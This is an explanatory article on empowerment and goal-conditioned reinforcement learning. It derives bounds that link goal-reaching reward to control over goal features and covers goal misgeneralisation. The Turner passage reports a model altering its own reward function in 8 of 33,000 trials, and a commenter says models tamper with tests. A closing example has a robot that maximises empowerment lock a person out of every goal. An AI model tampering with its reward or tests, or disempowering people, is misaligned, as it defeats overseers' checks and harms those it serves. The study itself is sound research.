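# Empowerment over goal features rather than the full state in multi-goal training

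## Agents trained on many goals, and empowerment as a measure of control

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one agent to bring about many different outcomes on request. The same robot may have to put a cup on the left of a table in one attempt and on the right in the next. The method comes from robotics, where it is used to get more than one skill out of one round of training. Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure, in bits, of how much an agent could influence its own future, regardless of its task. It comes from the study of adaptive behaviour, where it is a candidate explanation of why organisms without a pressing task still prefer some situations to others. The two ideas developed separately, but they are connected because an agent that can reach many goals on demand must have control over something. How the designer states the goals determines what the agent must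 control. Designers usually state them over a few chosen features of the world, such as the position of one object, and the reward then depends only on those features.

### One policy, many goals

In reinforcement learning, a state is a complete description of the world at one moment. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, where later rewards usually count somewhat less than earlier ones.

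A small example world has a table with eight cells in a row, a gripper over one of the cells, a cup in one of them, a lamp that is on or off, and a blind that is up or down. The agent can move the gripper, carry the cup, and work the lamp and the blind. Every action has one definite result, and with enough steps the agent can get from any arrangement to any other. A state is one full arrangement, so there are 8 × 8 × 2 × 2 = 256 states.

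Ordinary reinforcement learning would fix one task in this world and one reward to go with it. In goal-conditioned training the policy has a second input, the goal g. At the start of each episode (one attempt of limited length) the training program draws g from a goal distribution p(g) and holds it fixed until the episode ends. The policy receives both the state and the goal. The reward, however, compares the goal with only part of the state. The goal map, φ, takes a full state and returns that part, the goal features. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), a paper on robot control, gives the reward in a form that is now common:

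r(s, g) = 1 if d(φ(s), g) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

Here d is a measure of distance and ε is the tolerance, the largest distance from the goal that still counts as success. If φ returns the cup's cell and ε is zero, there are eight possible goals, and 32 states satisfy the goal "cup in cell 3", one for each combination of gripper, lamp and blind.

Many papers, including *ACDC* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), use a reward of 0 for success and −1 for every step without it. This is the same as giving 1 for success and 0 otherwise, then subtracting 1 at each step, so the two rewards rank policies identically when episodes have a fixed length. If the episode stops at the first success, the 0/−1 reward also penalises slowness.

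Each of the designer's choices changes what the agent has to learn. If p(g) covers only cells 1 and 2, the policy never has to learn the other six. If the tolerance is one cell, three placements (cells 2, 5 and 7) are enough to satisfy all eight goals. If φ returns the lamp as well as the cup, there are sixteen goals, and a policy that ignores the switch will fail about half of them. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) mentions images and linguistic descriptions as alternatives to coordinates, though φ is much less obvious for those.

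The familiar form of this scheme comes from robotics. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to push, slide and lift objects. The simulator's state held the angles and velocities of all the joints and the position, rotation and velocities of every object, while φ returned only the position of one object. Early attempts almost never succeed, so the method stores each failed attempt again, replacing the original goal with the features the attempt did reach. The attempt then counts as a success for the new goal. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) released a public set of such tasks, in which an object had to come within 5 cm of its target.

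A designer could let φ return the entire state, but success would then require the robot to reproduce every joint angle and velocity of the target state as well as the position of the object. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares, 2026) measured the effect on success rates in simulated tasks, using policies trained on recorded data. On the manipulation tasks, full-state goals gave an average success rate of 24.5 per cent by the benchmark's own criterion, which concerns the objects. Training with varying selections of coordinates raised this to 55.0 per cent, and training on exactly the features in the criterion raised it to 60.6 per cent. In a maze task where the state already matched the criterion, the three methods performed almost equally, at 47.2, 47.5 and 47.6 per cent. Designers therefore have a sound engineering reason to leave features out of the goal.

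### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

To say how much control an agent has over the cup, or over the whole room, requires a unit. Information theory supplies the bit. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. If the cup is equally likely to be in any of the eight cells, three yes-or-no questions settle where it is, and the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the cup is in cell 1 half the time and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other seven, the entropy falls to about 2.4 bits, because a guess at cell 1 is often right. The general formula, which Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) set out in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, is

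H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty about one variable that another variable removes:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. Suppose the agent has a panel of eight buttons. Let X be the button it presses, each with probability 1/8, and let Y be the cell where the cup ends up. If each button sends the cup to its own cell, Y has 3 bits of entropy, no doubt remains for an observer who saw the button, and the mutual information is 3 bits. Now make the mechanism sloppy, so that buttons 1 and 2 both drop the cup in cell 1 or cell 2 at random, buttons 3 and 4 do the same with cells 3 and 4, and so on along the row. The cup still turns up in all eight cells equally often, but 1 bit of doubt remains after each press, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If every button throws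 the cup into a random cell, the mutual information is zero, although the cup moves about as much as before. Variety in the outcomes is not control unless the agent's choice decides among them.

These figures depend on how often the agent presses each button. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y).

Suppose buttons 1 to 4 send the cup to cells 1 to 4, while buttons 5 to 8 all send it to cell 1. Pressing all eight equally often gives about 1.55 bits, since five of the eight buttons have the same effect. Pressing only the first four equally often gives 2 bits, the maximum for this panel. Salge and colleagues show that when each action has a single certain result, capacity equals the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach. With noise, this formula no longer holds, and one has to search for the best p(x) with an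 iterative algorithm.

### Empowerment was always relative to a sensor

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, applied this to an agent in its surroundings. The agent's actions are the message, the world is the channel, and the receiver is the agent's own sensor some steps later. Write A for a sequence of n actions and Y for the sensor reading after the last of them. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from one to the other:

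E = max over p(a) of I(A; Y).

Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures what the agent could do from its current state, and an agent that sits still may have a lot of it. An agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same reading has none, and one that can reliably bring about two distinguishable readings has 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues express the idea as a rule of conduct: "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

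The formula uses a sensor reading rather than the state of the world, so somebody has to choose the sensor. A companion paper from the same year, *Empowerment*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, illustrates this with a book. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if the sensor registers only which page is visible at the end, but not if it also registers the movement of the hands. The paper counted only what the agent itself perceives, so influence over a neuron that only a neurosurgeon could observe adds nothing. It also allowed any function of what happens after the actions to replace the momentary reading, and a goal map is one such function.

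An example with a box shows how much the choice of sensor matters. An agent on an infinite grid can move one cell at a time in four directions or stay put. Within five steps it can reach 61 cells, so with a sensor for its own position its empowerment is log₂ 61, about 5.93 bits, wherever it stands. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box that the agent can push. With the same sensor, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. With a sensor that also registered the box's position, it rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because two paths to the same cell may leave the box in different places. The agent could do the same things in both cases, and only the choice of which results to count differed. A box that the agent could not push blocked some paths and lowered empowerment slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst, whether or not the sensor registered the box. An object that the sensor does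 not register can therefore still affect empowerment if it affects something that the sensor does register. These are exact calculations in a toy world and involve no learning, but they are enough to show how the definition of empowerment depends on the sensor.

Later definitions often replace the sensor reading with the full final state, as in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015). A reader who starts from such papers could easily take empowerment to mean control over everything. Other work specifies which parts of the state the agent is to control. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the future state by a matrix C that selects those components. The full state is the special case in which C is the identity matrix.

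Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, deliberately restrict the variables they measure, because an agent might otherwise score highly by disturbing unimportant things that it can control. They count only the nine coordinates of the cubes in a three-cube task, and only the agent's inventory in Crafter, a game of survival and tool-making. They exclude health and hunger because a skill for lowering one's own health would otherwise qualify as control. The restriction applies only to the measure, and the policy still receives the full observation. The 2005 papers, by contrast, used one sensor both for what the agent perceives and for what counts as control. Goal-conditioned training also separates the two. An agent with cup goals has the lamp and the blind in its input, but its reward depends on neither.

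### Three bits or eight

Full-state empowerment, E_S, is the most information that the agent's choice of behaviour can carry about the later full state, from a given starting state. Goal-space empowerment, E_φ, is the same quantity with the later goal features in place of the full state. The table-top world is deterministic and the agent can reach every arrangement, so each quantity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. There are 256 final states, so E_S is 8 bits. If φ returns only the cup's cell, there are 8 outcomes and E_φ is 3 bits. If φ returns the cup's cell and the lamp's state, there are 16 outcomes and E_φ is 4 bits. With the cup as the only goal feature, 5 of the 8 bits concern omitted features: 3 for the gripper, 1 for the lamp and 1 for the blind.

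The counts are of final arrangements. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, define empowerment over whole trajectories, which in a deterministic world means counting the distinguishable ones. That number is larger here because many trajectories lead to the same final arrangement.

If training draws the eight cup goals with equal probability and rewards only the cup's position, a perfect policy moves the cup to a different position for each goal. This transmits 3 bits from the goal to the cup, so success of this kind gives a lower bound on E_φ. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, proved a general link between reaching goals and having control, but they assumed that goals and states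 are the same set. Such goals specify the full state, so the result does not determine what happens to the other 5 bits when goals specify only the cup's position.

The agent may still have a use for them. The Crafter agents of Ji and colleagues maximised empowerment over their inventory alone, yet early in training they learned to build houses at night, when enemies appear. A house is not part of the inventory, but it presumably helps because an agent that dies gathers nothing further. These agents had no goals to reach, so the case is only suggestive, but it raises a question about the gripper and the cup. If only the cup earns reward, does training encourage control over the cup alone, or also over whatever else in the room helps to move it?

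## How goal-reaching reward becomes a bound on control over the goal features

A short calculation derives the familiar reward for ending close to the goal from the mutual information between the goal and the result, which makes the link between reaching goals and having control exact. The gripper, the lamp and the blind drop out of the formula, so the reward measures only the agent's control over the goal features.

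### From mutual information to distance

Fix a starting state, and write G for the episode's goal and S_T for the state after its T steps. The information that the goal carries about the final goal features is

I(G; φ(S_T)) = H(G) − H(G | φ(S_T)).

H(G) depends only on the goal distribution. The other term is the doubt that remains for an observer who sees where the cup ended up and has to guess which goal the policy had received. Writing E[…] for an average over episodes (no relation to the empowerments E_S and E_φ), that doubt equals

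H(G | φ(S_T)) = −E[log p(G | φ(S_T))].

The true probabilities p(g | f) of each goal, given final features f, depend on everything the policy does under every goal, and for a large network nobody can compute them. The way round this is to substitute a guess, q(g | f), which may be any distribution over goals. For each f, the average of log p(g | f) − log q(g | f) under the true probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q, a measure of how badly q fits, and it is never negative. A poor guess can therefore only overstate the doubt, and

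I(G; φ(S_T)) ≥ H(G) + E[log q(G | φ(S_T))].

The two sides of the inequality differ by exactly the average divergence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace the inequality to David Barber and Felix Agakov's work on noisy channels, and its use for control to Mohamed and Rezende.

Now let q be a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, with a fixed width σ, centred on the features that the episode ended with. If the goal has k coordinates, then

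log q(g | f) = −‖g − f‖² / (2σ²) − (k/2) log(2πσ²).

The last term is the same in every episode, and so is H(G). Collecting both into a constant gives

I(G; φ(S_T)) ≥ −E[‖G − φ(S_T)‖²] / (2σ²) + constant.

Training can change only one term in the bound, the average squared distance between the goal and the achieved features. Maximizing a reward of minus the squared distance, given at the end of the episode, therefore raises a lower bound on the mutual information. The factor 1/(2σ²) only rescales the reward. The omitted features do not appear on the right-hand side because q depends only on φ(S_T).

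Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021) showed in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary goal-conditioned training is a special case of maximising a variational bound on empowerment, in which q is fixed rather than trained. Their main derivation takes goals to be full states and scores the states visited along the way, whereas the version above scores only the last one. Replacing s with φ(s) is a direct extension, because the derivation uses the state only through the input to q. An appendix already allows the centre of the Gaussian to be a general function of the state.

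For the pass/fail reward of 1 or 0, q can give one weight to the goals that the final features satisfy and another weight to the rest. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that, for equally likely goals, the best q of this kind gives

I(G; φ(S_T)) ≥ P log₂(P/c) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − c)).

P is the success rate, which is also the average reward, and c is the rate at which the same outcomes would satisfy a goal drawn at random. The theorem concerns a person's goals and whole trajectories, but its proof uses only whether each goal was achieved, which here depends on the cup's final cell. With eight cup goals and zero tolerance, c is 1/8. A policy that always succeeds then conveys at least 3 bits, one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at least 2.25 bits, and one that succeeds half the time at least 0.60 bits. The bound is zero at a success rate of 1/8, which a policy that never moves the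 cup would achieve.

### Empowerment as the ceiling

The argument so far gives a lower bound. Empowerment gives the upper bound, but we need to define it carefully because a goal-conditioned policy chooses its actions based on what it observes.

Let W be a label drawn before the episode from some distribution p(w), and let each value w select a complete policy π_w, which may respond to every state it meets. For a starting state s and a fixed number of steps T, define

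E_S(s) = max I(W; S_T) and E_φ(s) = max I(W; φ(S_T)),

where both maxima run over all distributions p(w) and all families of policies π_w. Klyubin and colleagues maximised over action sequences fixed in advance, which is a smaller set of options. In a deterministic world the difference disappears. In a noisy one it can be large. Suppose that the row of eight cells closes into a ring, that each action shifts the cup one cell either way or leaves it, and that a gust throws the cup into a random cell just after the episode begins. A sequence chosen in advance, such as three shifts clockwise, leaves the cup in a random cell, so the choice of sequence conveys 0 bits. A policy that observes where the cup landed can still bring it to any requested cell, and conveys 3 bits. Success at reaching goals can thus exceed empowerment over fixed sequences, and only the closed-loop definition can serve as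 a ceiling.

With feedback, actions depend on earlier states as well as on the goal. We therefore can't conclude that the outcome carries no more information about the goal than the actions do just because the goal influences the outcome through the actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues address this same difficulty differently, by replacing mutual information with directed information, which counts only the influence of actions on later states. Treating the label W as the input, as above, avoids the problem for final outcomes.

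With these definitions the ordering

I(G; φ(S_T)) ≤ E_φ(s) ≤ E_S(s)

takes two steps to prove. For the left-hand inequality, let W be the goal and let π_w be the trained policy with w as its goal input. This is one of the candidates over which E_φ takes the maximum, so it cannot exceed that maximum. For the right-hand inequality, take the label and the policies that attain E_φ. The function φ computes the features from the final state alone, so the features cannot carry more information about W than the state does. This is the data-processing inequality, and it gives I(W; φ(S_T)) ≤ I(W; S_T), which is at most E_S by definition.

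I(G; φ(S_T)) is also at most H(G), because observing φ(S_T) cannot remove more uncertainty about the goal than there was to begin with. For the table-top world, with enough steps to reach every arrangement, the values in bits are as follows.

| Goals in training | H(G) | I(G; φ(S_T)), perfect policy | E_φ | E_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in any of the eight cells | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Cup in any cell, lamp on or off | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
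| Cup in cell 1 or cell 2 only | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

In the last row, φ still returns the cup's cell and the agent could put the cup in any of eight cells, so E_φ remains 3 bits. But a policy that has mastered both goals already earns all the available reward with only 1 bit of control. Training changes how much of E_φ the policy uses, but not E_φ or E_S at a given state.

### Where the bound is loose

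A fixed q can underestimate a policy's control over the goal features. On the eight-cell row, with distance measured in cells and σ set to 1, a perfect policy has a squared distance of zero, yet the bound gives only about 1.67 of the true 3 bits. It falls short because the Gaussian spreads probability over neighbouring cells, although this policy never misses. Halving σ raises the bound to about 2.65 bits but also penalizes errors more heavily. For a policy whose average squared error is 1, the wider Gaussian guarantees 0.95 bits, while the narrower one gives a negative bound, which is useless because it holds for any policy. Choi and colleagues call the fixed Gaussian a very loose bound and tighten it by learning the variances.

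Some of this looseness is useful. A policy could swap neighbouring cells, sending the cup to cell 2 when asked for cell 1 and vice versa, and so on along the row. The final cell would still identify the goal without error, so the mutual information would be 3 bits, even though the policy would fail every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that relabelling the goals leaves mutual information unchanged and can reduce every chance of success to zero. A learned q would adapt to the swap, and the bound would reach the full 3 bits. That is harmless in skill discovery, where the agent's own skill codes have no prior meaning. A designer who wants the cup in cell 3 on request needs the fixed q, because it ties each goal to its proper outcome.

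Unreachable goals cause a different kind of gap. Suppose the goal list contains sixteen equally likely positions, eight of them beyond the edge of the table. H(G) is now 4 bits, but E_φ is still 3. A policy that reaches every possible goal, and leaves the cup in cell 1 when the goal is impossible, succeeds half the time. The pass/fail formula gives a lower bound of about 1.05 bits, whereas the true mutual information is about 2.22 bits. Better training cannot raise the success rate because half the goals are impossible.

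With a narrow goal distribution, such as the two-cell goals in the table, the bound may be tight but still give a designer little information about E_φ. A better choice of q would not uncover the other 2 bits, since training would reward the policy for learning them only if p(g) were wider. This is one motive for methods that learn the goal distribution.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues sampled 50,000 random one-step situations with eight actions and five outcomes, where each outcome was also a goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits. A policy that always chose the best action for its goal conveyed 0.497 bits, and the lower bound computed from its success rates alone was 0.274 bits. The situations omitted no features, so E_φ and E_S were equal, and the gaps came from noise in the outcomes and from the coarseness of a bound that uses only success and failure.

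### Two things called control-seeking

Whether goal-conditioned training produces agents that seek control depends on which of two things "seek control" means.

When I(G; φ(S_T)) rises, the policy can put the cup in more positions, or do so more reliably, on request. This is a property of the policy across all its goals, so no single episode shows it. Given the goal "cup in cell 3", a good policy moves the cup to cell 3 without showing that it could also have reached cell 6. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe that using the channel's full capacity generally requires random choices, while rational pursuit of a goal tends towards deterministic ones. The maximising policies in the definition of empowerment are used to score a state, not to describe how a goal-seeking agent behaves there.

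The phrase can also mean moving to states with a higher E_φ, from which the agent can reach more goals. Suppose moving the cup one cell takes one step, and three steps remain when the goal is announced. If the cup is in cell 1, the agent can reach cells 1 to 4, so it succeeds with half of the eight goals and E_φ over three steps is 2 bits. If the cup is in cell 4, the agent can reach cells 1 to 7, so it succeeds with seven of the eight goals and E_φ is about 2.81 bits. An agent waiting for its goal therefore gets more reward on average by keeping the cup near the middle of the row.

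Once the agent knows the goal, this advantage disappears. For an agent with the goal "cup in cell 1", the best place for the cup is cell 1, where E_φ over three steps is lowest. Most goal-conditioned training, including the robot-arm tasks of Andrychowicz and colleagues, supplies the goal at the first step and resets the world after each episode. Such training rewards the repertoire but gives the agent no general reason to prefer states with many options. If a new goal may arrive without a reset, however, the agent gains by returning to the middle after each success.

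Even in that case, the reward does not track E_φ exactly. Cells 4 and 5 both offer seven destinations and therefore the same 2.81 bits. But if half of all goals require the cup to be in cell 8 and the rest are spread evenly over the other cells, holding the cup in cell 5 gives a success rate of 93 per cent, while holding it in cell 4 gives 50 per cent. The reward weights each destination by the probability that a goal will require it, whereas empowerment weights destinations only by how much they add to the channel's capacity.

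Even when the goal is known, the reward favors some control over features that no goal mentions. The cup can't move without the gripper, so a policy that disabled the gripper too early would fail. But the reward supports control of the gripper only as far as the current goal requires.

### Whether the policy aims at what the reward measures

A common objection to the argument so far is that it covers what earns reward but leaves open what a trained policy is trying to do, if anything. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) is the best-known statement of this objection. Turner argues that in model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards it receives, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Similarly, someone who enjoys pizza with friends becomes more likely to act on thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby", but the enjoyment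 need not create any thought about enjoyment. An agent is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense only if it reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward.

Turner accepts that training selects for policies with high reward, but denies that this settles the question, because the same selection favours anything that correlates with reward. If the goal is always the only red object in view, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce organisms that aim for genetic fitness.

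In a 2025 follow-up essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdrew the argument that reward-directed thinking would come too late in training to become dominant. Language models have been exposed to the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so such thinking may already be present for training to strengthen. Turner still held the main claim, citing an experiment in which Anthropic tried to gradually lead its model Claude towards altering its own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. One commenter replied that recent models seem directed at solving the task as it is scored, tampering with tests where that works, and that this is closer to reward than to what the user intended. The dispute is open, and the answer may differ between a small maze-running network and a language model.

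The bound does not depend on the answer, because its derivation uses only how often each goal and each outcome occur together. It holds whether a policy plans towards reward, plans towards the cup, or does not plan at all. If a policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time across eight equally likely cup goals, the cup's position carries at least 2.25 bits of information about the goal, so at least that much control over the position is possible from that starting state. Turner's objection does undermine the further inference that the policy aims to control the cup and will keep doing so when circumstances change. The bound does not support that inference, because the frequencies in the formula come from training.

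### Features that coincide in training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. They use the term for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but applies them to something other than the rewarded goal. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect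 coins everywhere.

The CoinRun agent had one task and received no goal as input. Training on many goals gives some protection against this failure. If a policy heads for the same place regardless of its goal, its destination conveys 0 bits about the goal, and with eight equally likely goals it succeeds one time in eight. A high success rate over varied goals therefore rules out a policy that always heads for the same place.

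The bound does not distinguish control over the goal feature from control over another feature that always moves with it. Suppose a red coaster sits under the cup, and the two always travel together in training. The policies "bring the cup to cell 3" and "bring the coaster to cell 3" then earn the same reward and have the same mutual information with the goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a theoretical paper from 2026, calls such a case goal-environment ambiguity. If somebody later takes the cup off the coaster, the policy may carry the empty coaster to each requested cell. It would still exercise 3 bits of control, but over an object that is not part of any goal. The goal map φ would not be the cause, since it returned the cup's cell throughout.

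Experiments confirm that agents resolve such ambiguities in ways the reward does not determine. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, following colour over shape, 89 per cent of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of fixed colour and shape, some in one stage and others in two stages with different objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first in 276 test pairings. These agents usually followed shape over colour, the reverse of the earlier result, but the preference varied with the training object. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects.

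The preferences were consistent enough that a single score per object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, predicted the favoured object in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairings, excluding near-ties. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent, so the dominance of shape may well be peculiar to their set-up. The persistence is less likely to be a quirk of one object, because it appeared across the two-stage agents as a group. A policy's behaviour in a new situation can therefore depend on goals that its most recent training never used.

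A third maze in the study by Langosco and colleagues bears more directly on upstream features, because training there produced a tendency to acquire a means to reward that persisted when it was no longer useful. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so it always made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless and collecting them took time.

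Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that training can fail to rule out a policy that pursues the wrong feature when the share of situations that reveal the error is no larger than the shortfall in reward that training tolerates. Suppose the total reward of an episode is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and pursuing the wrong feature loses reward only in a fraction α of training situations. A policy that pursues the wrong feature everywhere then loses at most α on average. If training stops within ε of the best possible average, and α is at most ε, that policy is an acceptable result.

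In the coaster example, suppose the cup and the coaster are apart in one training episode out of a hundred, and the policy always follows the coaster. It succeeds in 99 per cent of episodes, so the pass/fail formula guarantees 2.89 of the possible 3 bits of control over the cup. That guarantee is correct for the training mixture, but the same policy may have no control over the cup in a deployment where the two are always apart.

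Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their theorem with a simulated mouse in a maze, where the cheese was usually in one corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10 per cent of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere, a much larger share than had sufficed in CoinRun. They also tried training methods that select the mazes where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. These methods repeatedly select mazes that expose the wrong goal, and all of them succeeded when only 1 per cent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. They were less reliable in a more complex task with keys and chests, where the best achievable reward was hard to estimate. They also can't correct the wrong goal if the cheese is always in the corner and the method has no way to move it, because no maze then exposes the error.

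## When full-state control and control over goals favour different situations

Although E_φ ≤ E_S at every starting state, the two quantities may rank starting states differently. An agent that prefers situations with high E_S could therefore end up somewhere that an agent with goals to reach would avoid. In November 2026 Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed such a case, as well as one in which the outcome reveals the goal but the goal is never achieved.

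### A robot, a person and an unknown goal

In their setting, a person pursues one of N goals for T steps. A robot that does not know the goal acts at the same time, which affects what the person's actions do. Empowerment is an attractive target for such a robot because raising it should open up as many future states as possible without the robot having to infer which of them the person wants (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, 2025).

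Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Their alternative starts from C_g, the probability that the person would reach goal g if they were trying to, discounted for delay. Individual power combines these probabilities over all candidate goals:

log₂ Σ C_g^ζ.

A larger ζ gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes with certainty has 3 bits of individual power.

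Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect attainment to empowerment through the trajectory ξ, the whole sequence of states in the window:

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E_ξ.

B is a lower bound that depends only on attainment. The goal information, I(G; ξ), is how much an observer learns about the goal from the trajectory. I(A → ξ) is the directed information from the person's actions to the trajectory. E_ξ, a form of empowerment, is the largest value I(A → ξ) could take under any behaviour. It is at least as large as E_S because the trajectory includes the final state.

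The proof of the left-hand inequality uses an observer who guesses whichever goal the trajectory satisfied. This observer is right at least as often as the person succeeds, and Fano's inequality limits how uncertain such an observer can remain about the goal. B equals the pass/fail bound with c = 1/N if the N goals are equally likely, no trajectory satisfies two of them, ζ is 1 and there is no discount. If the person succeeds less often than blind guessing would, B is zero. The middle inequality holds because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. The last one holds because E_ξ is a maximum over candidate behaviours that include the person's actual behaviour.

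Individual power does not belong at the bottom of the chain. Heitzig and Potham proved that individual power is at least as large as empowerment for a single rational choice when every outcome is a goal and ζ = 1. For example, if each of two actions brings about its own outcome 90 per cent of the time and the other outcome the rest of the time, individual power is log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85 bits, while empowerment is 0.53 bits.

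Much of this applies to a single agent. A robot with a fixed policy is part of the person's surroundings, so the chain holds for any goal-conditioned policy in a fixed environment, including a gripper with cup goals. The robot is needed only for the choice between two sets of surroundings. A lone agent faces a comparable choice when it can move to either of two states in which different things respond to its actions.

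### Why feedback calls for directed information

Suppose the lamp flickers at random and its switch is disconnected. At each of n steps, the agent pushes the switch to match the lamp's previous state. The pushes reveal every state of the lamp except the final one, so the mutual information between the pushes and the lamp's states is n − 1 bits, even though the agent has no influence on the lamp. Permuter, Weissman and Goldsmith (2009), in *Finite State Channels With Time-Invariant Deterministic Feedback*, use an equivalent example, a useless channel whose input repeats its previous output, to show that mutual information is the wrong measure when there is feedback.

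Directed information is the sum

I(A → Y) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁).

Each term measures how much knowing the actions so far improves a forecast of the next state when the earlier states are already known. For the disconnected switch, every term is zero. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with James Massey's conservation law, which states that mutual information equals the directed information from actions to states plus the directed information from past states to actions. In the lamp example, all n − 1 bits flow from the lamp to the agent. If the chain used mutual information instead, its right-hand inequality would fail, because n − 1 bits would exceed an empowerment of zero.

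Mutual information can also be too low. On the windy ring of eight cells, the final cell carries 3 bits about the goal, but the agent's shifts alone carry 0 bits about the final cell, because the same shifts lead to every cell equally often, depending on where the cup landed. Directed information accounts for the landing place because each term conditions on the earlier states.

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) credit Capdepuy (2011) with redefining empowerment as maximum directed information. This change can affect where an agent that maximises empowerment prefers to be. In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra built a grid in which neighbouring cells allow different moves, moves sometimes fail, and an agent that loses track of its cell gets stuck in a corner for a long time. Empowerment over fixed action sequences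 was very low in the open part of the grid and fell further as the sequences grew longer, so an agent maximising it would stay in a safe corridor. An agent that observes its position before each move does not have this reason to stay there.

### Seven switches and four rooms

Empowerment and attainment can favour opposite situations even without noise. In one example, a person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms and has four possible goals, one for entering each room. The hall also has a board of seven switches that are not part of any goal. At each of three steps, the person can enter a room, flip a switch or wait, and once they enter a room they stay there. The robot can either power the board and lock the doors, or open the doors and cut the power to the board.

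With the board live, each step has eight distinguishable results. The person can make one of seven flips or change nothing, since trying a locked door has the same result as waiting. Three steps give 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. With the doors open, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hall throughout, which gives 13 trajectories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises E_ξ therefore locks the doors, which leaves the person unable to reach any goal, although they could reach every goal with certainty if the doors were open.

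| Measure | Board live, doors locked | Doors open, board dead |
|---|---|---|
| E_ξ (whole trajectories) | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| E_S (final states) | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| E_φ (final location) | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Goal information of a person pursuing their goal | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Success rate | 0% | 100% |

For N goals, m switches and T steps, E_ξ is T log₂(m + 1) with the board live and log₂(NT + 1) with the doors open. An extra step multiplies the number of trajectories by m + 1 with the board live, but adds only N trajectories with the doors open. With seven switches and four goals, E_ξ after ten steps is 30 bits with the board live and 5.36 bits with the doors open. Extra switches increase E_ξ only when the board is live. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that if the switches outnumber the goals, E_ξ is higher with the board live at every horizon, and that the difference grows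 without limit as either switches or steps increase.

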